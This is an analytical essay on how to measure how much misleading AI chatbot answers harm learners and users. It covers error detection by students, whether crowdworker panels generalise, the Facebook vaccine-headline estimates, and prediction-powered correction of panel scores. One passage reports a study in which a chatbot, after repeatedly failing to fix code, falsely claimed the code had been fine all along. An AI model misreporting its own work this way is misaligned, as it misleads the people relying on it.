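In *Can learners navigate imperfect generative pedagogical chatbots*, participants had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting a chatbot's error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, while those whose chatbot made none got 60% to 66% right. This gap of at least 30 points is between wrong teaching and correct teaching. Isolating the effect of the errors would require a comparison group with neutral teaching or none, and the gap would probably be smaller, since a correct chatbot presumably helps. The abstract also describes the study as a quasi-experiment, which makes it harder to be sure that the errors alone produced the gap.

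Enrolled students who know they are looking for mistakes seem to do better, though they still miss many. In *VArsity* (2025), 30 students on a power engineering course looked for three errors in a ChatGPT answer. Eleven found all three, five found two, seven found one and seven found none, for a total of 50 out of a possible 90, or 56%. One student solved the problem first, got the same wrong answer as ChatGPT and was unsure how to proceed. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison with Li's 15%. Still, a panel study that asks people to "find the mistakes" will probably make them look more alert than students doing their homework.

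Younger students can also notice errors, at least in some settings. Helal, Holthaus and colleagues had 77 primary school pupils do maths in their classroom with a robot that ran on ChatGPT and sometimes gave wrong answers. Most pupils in each year group could tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Spotting a wrong answer to a sum one can do is much easier than noticing a false claim about an unfamiliar topic, so the result need not conflict with Li's.

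An error can also do less harm than it appears to. In an experiment that Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues report in *Math Education with Large Language Models*, people who saw explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers learned more than people who saw only correct answers, but less than people who saw correct explanations. If seeing only the correct answer is the neutral condition, the flawed explanations have a controlled score below zero. People could apparently learn a method from an explanation with wrong numbers. The statistics chatbot's errors did much more harm, perhaps because they concerned the facts that participants were trying to learn.

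How researchers plant the errors affects what they can conclude. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), school students wrote instructions for their own chatbots. Whenever another model rated the instructions as unclear or incoherent, the system replaced the chatbot's reply with a fluent but wrong one, without telling the student. This is a sensible way to teach students that vague instructions are risky, but the students who wrote the weakest instructions saw the most errors. If they also believed more false claims, a researcher could not tell whether this was because they saw more errors or because they were less able. Assigning the errors at random would avoid this problem.

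Students may also realise that they are in a study and draw conclusions from that. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a participant whose chatbot repeatedly failed to correct some code and finally claimed that the code had been fine all along. The participant concluded that the task was impossible, the researchers had played a trick and the study had something to do with psychology. In an ordinary class, the same student might have asked the teacher.

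### Knowledge, repetition and correction

Students ask questions because they don't yet know the subject, which also makes errors hard for them to detect. Li told her university that some participants checked the chatbot only when it contradicted what they already knew. This works badly for beginners, who know little that the chatbot could contradict. Participants with less prior knowledge lost more accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, and those with less chatbot experience were less likely to report its errors. Both measured differences suggest that a panel of educated adults who use chatbots every week would be harder to mislead than a class new to a topic.

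Adults don't always know more than students. A 45-year-old crowdworker may have forgotten how to find the slope of a line, while the students in Turkey had just watched their teacher solve an example. For most school subjects, giving both groups a short test before they see the chatbot's answer would be more reliable than guessing which group knows more.

Students also use the same tool repeatedly. Suppose a student asks a chatbot 20 questions in a term, one answer in five is wrong, and each wrong answer has a 30% chance of leaving her with a false belief. She will pick up 20 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 1.2 false beliefs on average. The 30% might fall after she loses marks because of an error, or rise as she comes to trust a mostly helpful tool. A panel that reads one answer can't show which happens.

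Some evidence covers repeated use, but not planted errors. Over the four sessions of Bastani and colleagues' study, most students with GPT Base kept asking for answers, whereas those with GPT Tutor exchanged more messages with it as they gained experience. At the MIT Media Lab, 67 participants used a chatbot to help them judge misinformation in three sessions over four weeks. It helped them at the time, but they did not necessarily get better at spotting misinformation on their own, and some got worse. A single-session panel would have shown only the immediate benefit.

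Teachers and exams correct some of students' false beliefs. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in British classrooms, experts supervised the messages of an AI tutor called LearnLM. Students who used it did about as well on immediate measures of learning as those with human tutors, and both groups did better than students who received only prewritten hints. This result applies to a supervised tutor, whereas a student who uses an ordinary chatbot at home may not have her mistakes corrected until someone marks her work. An exam will correct only the mistakes that its questions reveal.

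Researchers could measure these corrections by testing students right after a chatbot's answer and again after the teacher has returned their work. If 40 of 100 students believe a false rule at the first test and 10 still do at the second, a panel that correctly predicted the first figure would overstate the lasting harm by a factor of four. If the teacher never revisits the topic, the first figure might be the better estimate.

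None of these studies gave the same planted errors to crowdworkers and enrolled students, so the direction of the panel's error can only be inferred. When a topic is new to the students and familiar to the panel, the panel's results will probably underestimate how many students believe a wrong answer just after reading it. The direction is unknown for beliefs at the end of a term, because it depends on how often students encounter further errors and how often someone corrects them.

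## The same material shown to different groups

The most direct way to test whether a result from crowdworkers holds for another group is to run the same experiment on both. Social scientists have often done this with survey experiments, in which participants read a short text and then report an attitude or an intention. The results are encouraging, but they are only partly reassuring for research on misleading AI answers, because those answers differ from the texts used in these experiments.

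### Survey experiments on MTurk and national samples

*Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples* (Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix, 2018) reanalysed 27 experiments that researchers had run on a national sample of Americans and then repeated, with identical procedures, on MTurk. Most of the national samples came from a panel that recruits people through randomly selected telephone numbers or addresses and gives them internet access if they lack it. Two earlier papers by members of the same team had compared the average effects in these experiments and found correlations of 0.75 and 0.85 between the MTurk and national results.

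Coppock and colleagues tested whether the agreement held within subgroups defined by age, education, gender, ideology, party and race. They compared each subgroup's response on MTurk with the same subgroup's response in the national sample. The difference was statistically significant in 59 of 393 comparisons (15%), compared with about 20 expected by chance alone. No effect was significant in both samples but with opposite signs.

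The lack of reversals is weaker evidence than it seems, because a reversal is hard to detect in a small subgroup. Suppose a message raises support for a policy by a tenth of a standard deviation among older people in the national sample and lowers it by the same amount among older people on MTurk. With 300 older people in each sample, each effect would be significant in the right direction about 14% of the time, and both would be about 2% of the time.

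The samples were also smaller than the published total of 101,745 survey responses suggests. According to *Errata On Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018)*, that total counts some people more than once and includes others who took the same survey but were not in the experiment. The analyses used 69,599 observations. For an experiment on offers of compensation to patients, the count falls from 5,243 to 640. The corrections do not change any of the estimated effects.

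The MTurk data also predate 2019. MTurk participants in Kay's 2025 study tended to agree with pairs of opposite statements, which suggests that repeating the experiments later might have found much less agreement between the MTurk and national results. The 27 experiments compare how reasonably attentive crowdworkers and a national sample respond to the same text.

### Why the two samples agreed

The groups may agree because everyone responds to these texts in much the same way, so it hardly matters who reads them. Or people may respond differently, but those who respond strongly are about as common on MTurk as in the country as a whole.

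To decide between these explanations, Coppock and colleagues compared subgroups within each experiment. If a text really affected women more than men, for example, the difference should appear in both samples. But subgroups with larger effects in the national sample did not tend to have larger effects on MTurk, and most subgroup effects were close to the experiment's average. In 25 of the 27 experiments, the samples did not differ significantly in how effects varied across subgroups, although some of the tests had little chance of detecting a difference.

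The researchers concluded that the samples agreed mainly because the effects varied little between people. In the transfer formula, *m*(*x*) was roughly the same for every type of person they could identify, so the mix of types made little difference. An earlier comparison by Krupnikov and Levine also fits this explanation. They studied messages that they expected to affect subgroups differently, and their MTurk results correlated at only 0.41 with those from a YouGov sample.

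A misleading answer may well be similar to Krupnikov and Levine's messages, because its effect can depend on what readers already know. Coppock and colleagues did not measure what participants knew about the subject. Their closest measure was education, but a graduate degree in history does little to help someone judge an answer about a stroke drug.

Comparing a panel with a national sample also can't reveal much about specialists, because both contain so few of them. The earlier scores for "not statistically significant" were 0.05 among lay readers and 0.55 among scientists. The phrase would therefore score 0.05 in a panel without scientists, and 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.55 = 0.055 in a national sample where 1% are scientists. These two scores are nearly the same, but both are too low for scientists by a factor of ten or more.

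A result about attitudes also may not apply to how far people's estimates are from the truth. Suppose 30% of patients get a side effect, and one answer raises everyone's estimate by 20 percentage points compared with a neutral answer. After the neutral answer, students in a pharmacology class would all say 30%, while half of a crowdworker panel would say 10% and half would say 50%. The other answer would raise the students' average error from 0 to 20 points but leave the panel's average error at 20 points.

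| Receivers | Beliefs after neutral answer | Beliefs after misleading answer | Raw scores | Controlled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | all 30% | all 50% | 0 and 20 | 20 |
| Crowdworkers | half 10%, half 50% | half 30%, half 70% | 20 and 20 | 0 |

The answer moved everyone's belief by 20 points, so a comparison of average beliefs would show the same effect in both groups. But it moved half of the crowdworkers onto the truth and the other half further away from it, so their controlled score is 0. A researcher comparing two groups should therefore report how far the answer moved each group's beliefs as well as the two scores.

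Coppock and colleagues also kept the text, the questions and the online setting the same, and changed only the people. They caution that their results don't show whether an experiment captures what happens outside it. Jin and colleagues found unexplained differences between laboratories, which may be partly due to conditions that everyone at a site shares. A clinic differs from a paid online survey in many such conditions.

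### Students, crowdworkers and a representative sample

Snowberg and Yariv (2021), in *Testing the Waters*, compared several groups on the same set of tasks. According to the American Economic Association's *Beyond the lab* (2021), they began with an online survey of about 90% of the roughly 900 undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). The survey measured behaviour such as risk-taking, lying and altruism, and students earned $29 on average, depending on their choices. Snowberg and Yariv then gave the survey to a more representative sample of 1,000 people in the US, to MTurk workers, and to a couple of hundred students at the University of British Columbia, in case Caltech students were unusual.

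Relationships between behaviours were similar across the samples, but the levels of those behaviours differed. Students at both universities came closer to what economists would expect of a perfectly rational person, and the other samples gave noisier answers. Snowberg gave the example of people's tendency to value money now over money later, which was weaker among students. That difference doesn't matter for a policy that depends only on whether people have the tendency, but it does matter for one that depends on how strong the tendency is.

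The same distinction between relationships and levels applies to misleading answers. Snowberg and Yariv's results give some reason to hope that claims about relationships, such as "people who know the base rate are less misled", carry over to other groups, but less reason to hope this for claims about levels, such as "this answer misleads 20% of patients". Snowberg and Yariv also suggest that student behaviour can serve as a bound on behaviour in other populations. This would work for misleadingness scores only if students were always the most misled group or always the least, and no group is either for every answer.

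Nearly 100 Caltech students also repeated the survey in a laboratory, and their responses were virtually identical to their online ones. This suggests that moving people from a laptop at home to a supervised room need not change their responses much. It offers little evidence about how they would respond in a situation where the answer concerns their own health.

### Comparisons that involve AI answers

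An equivalent test for AI answers would show the same answers, including a neutral one, to crowdworkers and to patients, students or practitioners, and compare everyone's beliefs with the truth. Bean and colleagues tested only crowdworkers, Gaube and colleagues only physicians, and Bastani and colleagues only school students, so none of them compared the groups. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that gave the same AI output to members of two professions.

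A researcher can test how well one profession would have stood in for the other. In Gaube and colleagues' X-ray experiment, using the less specialised physicians in place of radiologists would have overstated radiologists' error rate after wrong advice by about 12 percentage points. But it would have given an almost exact estimate of how much more accurate radiologists were after right advice than after wrong advice.

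The respiratory experiment by Jabbour and colleagues shows the opposite pattern. With bad AI estimates on screen, nurse practitioners and physician assistants were nearly as accurate as physicians, but the estimates had reduced their accuracy much more than they had reduced physicians' accuracy. The margins of error are wide, so the contrast between the two experiments could be partly due to chance. Still, it would be unwise to assume that an effect always carries over from one group to another better than a level does, or the reverse.

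A proper test is hard to run partly because it needs so many people. Suppose an experiment needs 200 crowdworkers, 100 per answer, to have a good chance of detecting an answer's controlled score. Now suppose the score is half as large among patients, and we want the same chance of detecting that difference. The difference is half the size of the original effect, so each group must be four times as large. Subtracting one controlled score from the other also doubles the variance, which doubles the required group size again. The test therefore needs 800 people in each of four groups, or 3,200 in total, including 1,600 patients.

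A smaller comparison will often find no significant difference between crowdworkers and patients even when a large one exists. With 100 people in each of the four groups, the researcher would have about a one in six chance of detecting that the score is half as large among patients. She should report the range of differences consistent with her data. If the panel scores 0.20 and the patients' score could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.40, the study has not shown that the finding carries over to patients.

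### From survey participants to Facebook's users

In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand used panel results to estimate how much links on Facebook had reduced Americans' willingness to be vaccinated against COVID-19 in the first three months of 2021. They did not directly test the much larger audience that saw the links. Much of the material was misleading but not false. The most viewed link was to a news story about a doctor who died two weeks after getting the vaccine. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but the headline strongly implied that the vaccine was to blame, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024).

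VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes the two experiments behind the estimate. In the first, 8,603 Americans recruited through Lucid saw either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. Before and after seeing it, they reported how willing they were to be vaccinated. A single piece of misinformation lowered their intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average. In the second, 10,122 Americans went through the same procedure with 90 widely shared articles about vaccines.

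Separate participants rated the headlines on qualities such as how surprising and how plausible they were. The only quality that consistently predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was harmful to health. Once the researchers took this into account, whether the headline was false made no significant difference. They used such ratings, together with language-processing software, to predict the effect of 13,206 links, and weighted each prediction by how many times Facebook users had seen the link.

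Links flagged by fact-checkers received 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views. CIDRAP's *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that these links lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per user, compared with 2.28 points for unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine. A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure for the flagged links. Facebook had about 233 million users in the United States, so there was about one flagged view for every 27 users. If each view lowered intentions by 1.5 points, the average drop would be 1.5 / 27, or about 0.06 points per user.

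The estimate for Facebook's users depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Facebook users respond like survey participants | Careless participants make the measured effect too small |
| People who see many such headlines respond like those who see few | Facebook may show them mostly to people who already distrust the vaccine |
| A view on Facebook has the same effect as reading a headline in a survey | Users may scroll past it |
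| The effects of successive headlines add up | A tenth headline may change less than the first |
| Ratings predict the effects of untested headlines | The researchers tested only 130 headlines, about 1% of the number of links |
| Lower intentions last and lead to fewer vaccinations | People may forget the headline before their appointment |

The first assumption has some support. In the Lucid experiment, the effect of misinformation did not vary significantly with age, gender, party or earlier intentions. But differences between subgroups are hard to detect when the average effect is only 1.5 points, even with thousands of participants. The use of headlines alone has better support, since Walsh reports in *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news* that more than 90% of people browsing social media read only the headline.

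The assumption about who sees the headlines can matter even if the survey participants match Facebook's users. Suppose half of all users see 20 headlines each, and each headline lowers their willingness to be vaccinated by only 0.1 points because most had already decided against the vaccine. The other half see none, but each headline would lower their willingness by 0.3 points. The average loss in the survey would be 0.2 points per headline, and the average user sees 10 headlines, so the projected loss is 2 points per user. The true average loss is 0.5 × 20 × 0.1 = 1 point. If the heavy viewers were instead the more easily persuaded half, the projection would be too low.

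These assumptions affect the estimated size of the harm more than the comparison between flagged and unflagged links. If only half of lost intentions led to lost vaccinations, both estimates would halve, and the unflagged links would still have done 46 times as much harm. The ranking would reverse only if the researchers had overestimated the effect of unflagged links, relative to flagged ones, by a factor of more than 46.

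The estimate of about 3 million lost vaccinations is much less certain. MIT Sloan says it came from an exploratory analysis. A 2.3-point drop in intentions to vaccinate among 233 million users is about 5.4 million people, so the estimate implies that only a little over half of them went unvaccinated as a result. VaccineNation calls the estimated effect on intentions a lower bound because the data exclude photos, videos and text posts. That is correct only if the other assumptions hold, because errors in some of them could make the estimate too high.

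A chatbot developer could make a similar projection by multiplying each answer's panel score by the number of people who received it. But panel data alone can't show whether those people respond like the panel, so the developer would have to test at least some of the answers on them.

### Correcting a large panel with a small target sample

A developer may be able to afford to test 200 answers on crowdworkers but only 20 on patients. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to combine the two sets of results. The method was designed for scientists with many cheap machine-learning predictions and a few expensive measurements. It requires no assumption about how good the predictions are, so the panel's score for an answer can serve as a prediction of the target users' score. For averages, the formula is essentially the "difference estimator"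 that survey statisticians have long used.

Suppose the 200 answers have an average controlled score of 0.12 in the panel. The developer picks 20 of them at random and shows them to target users, among whom they score 0.18 on average. The same 20 answers score 0.13 in the panel. The panel was therefore too low by 0.05 on these answers, and the developer adds that amount to its average for all 200:

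corrected estimate = 0.12 + (0.18 − 0.13) = 0.17

The estimate is slightly below the target users' average of 0.18 because the 20 answers happened to be a little more misleading than usual. They scored 0.13 in the panel, compared with 0.12 for the full set, and the correction assumes the same difference for target users.

How precise the estimate is depends on how consistent the panel's error is. Let *D* be the target users' score minus the panel's score for a given answer, and let *S*_D be the standard deviation of *D* across answers. If the developer wants the average for these 200 answers, the variance of the corrected estimate is

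variance = (1/20 − 1/200) × *S*_D² = 0.045 × *S*_D²

If the panel's score is too low by exactly 0.05 on every answer, *S*_D is zero and 20 answers are enough to correct all 200 perfectly. The same is true of any constant error, however large. The panel's average over the 200 answers adds no variance, because the developer wants to know about only those 200. Angelopoulos and colleagues consider a different case, in which *n* answers are tested on target users, *N* other answers are tested only on the panel, and both groups are samples from a larger set. The variance is then *S*_D²/*n* + *S*_P²/*N*, where *S*_P is the standard deviation of the panel's scores.

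### When the correction is too noisy

The developer could also ignore the panel and use the target users' average of 0.18. The variance would then be 0.045 × *S*_T², where *S*_T is the standard deviation of the target users' scores across answers. Using the panel helps only if *S*_D is smaller than *S*_T, which requires the correlation between panel and target users' scores to be greater than *S*_P / (2 × *S*_T). That threshold is 0.5 if both sets of scores vary equally.

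*PPI++* (2023) addresses the problem by giving the panel a weight, λ, which depends on how well it predicts:

weighted estimate = λ × 0.12 + (0.18 − λ × 0.13)

This equals the corrected estimate of 0.17 when λ = 1 and the target users' average of 0.18 when λ = 0. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses the same idea to reduce the human labour needed to evaluate AI output. According to the paper, the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, and with a suitable λ its variance is no greater than it would be without the predictions.

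The table shows approximate 95% margins of error for the example if both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 across answers. The last column uses the best possible λ, which here equals the correlation.

| Correlation between panel and target scores | Target users only | Corrected, λ = 1 | Corrected, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | ±0.042 | ±0.026 | ±0.025 |
| 0.5 | ±0.042 | ±0.042 | ±0.036 |
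| 0.2 | ±0.042 | ±0.053 | ±0.041 |

With a correlation of 0.2, the simple correction is worse than discarding the panel's data, and even the best weighting is barely better than discarding it. The developer also can't be sure which λ is best. If she observes a correlation of 0.5 across 20 answers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. She could choose λ more safely from an earlier study of similar answers, because she could then fix it before seeing the new data.

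The developer might also wonder whether to correct the panel's score at all. The uncorrected score of 0.12 is off by the average difference between the two groups, and correcting it replaces that error with a random one. If *S*_D is 0.30, the correction has a standard error of about 0.064 and a margin of error of ±0.125, so the observed difference of 0.05 could easily be chance. If the true difference is smaller than 0.064, the uncorrected score will typically be closer to the truth than the corrected one. But she doesn't know the true difference, and the uncorrected score comes with no indication of how wrong it might be, whereas the correction's wide margin of error at least shows that 20 answers were not enough.

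*S*_D can be large simply because too few people read each answer. Suppose that for each of 20 answers, 10 patients read it and 10 others read a neutral answer, and that about 30% of each group end up with a wrong belief. Each controlled score then has a standard error of about 0.2, and the average over the 20 answers has a margin of error of about ±0.09, even though the developer recruited 400 patients. With 50 patients per group, the margin falls to ±0.04, but the developer needs 2,000 patients or has to ask each one about several answers. "A small target sample" can therefore refer to a small number of answers, even when many people took part.

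The 20 answers must also be chosen at random. If the developer picks the answers that seemed most misleading in the panel, their panel scores will be high partly by luck, and the correction will be too low. She also must not adjust the panel until it matches the target users on those 20 answers, for instance by trying different exclusion rules, because the panel would then look more accurate than it is on the other 180.

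Even a random selection can miss the answers on which the two groups differ most. Suppose the target users are scientists, and 5 of the 200 answers contain a phrase like "not statistically significant", which misleads scientists far more than it misleads crowdworkers. A random selection of 20 answers has about a 59% chance of missing all 5. The two groups might then agree closely on every answer tested, and the developer would report a small correction with a narrow margin of error. If the selection includes one of the 5, that answer could account for the whole correction. A difference of 1.00 on one answer and 0 on the other 19 averages 0.05, the same as a difference of 0.05 on all 20.

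To guard against this, the developer can ask a few scientists to read all 200 answers and mark phrases that their colleagues might misinterpret. She can then test every marked answer on target users, apply the correction only to the rest, and weight the two averages by the number of answers in each group. If the scientists mark 10 answers that average 0.50 among target users, and the corrected average for the other 190 is 0.13, the overall score is (10 × 0.50 + 190 × 0.13) / 200, or about 0.15. She also learns which answers to rewrite.
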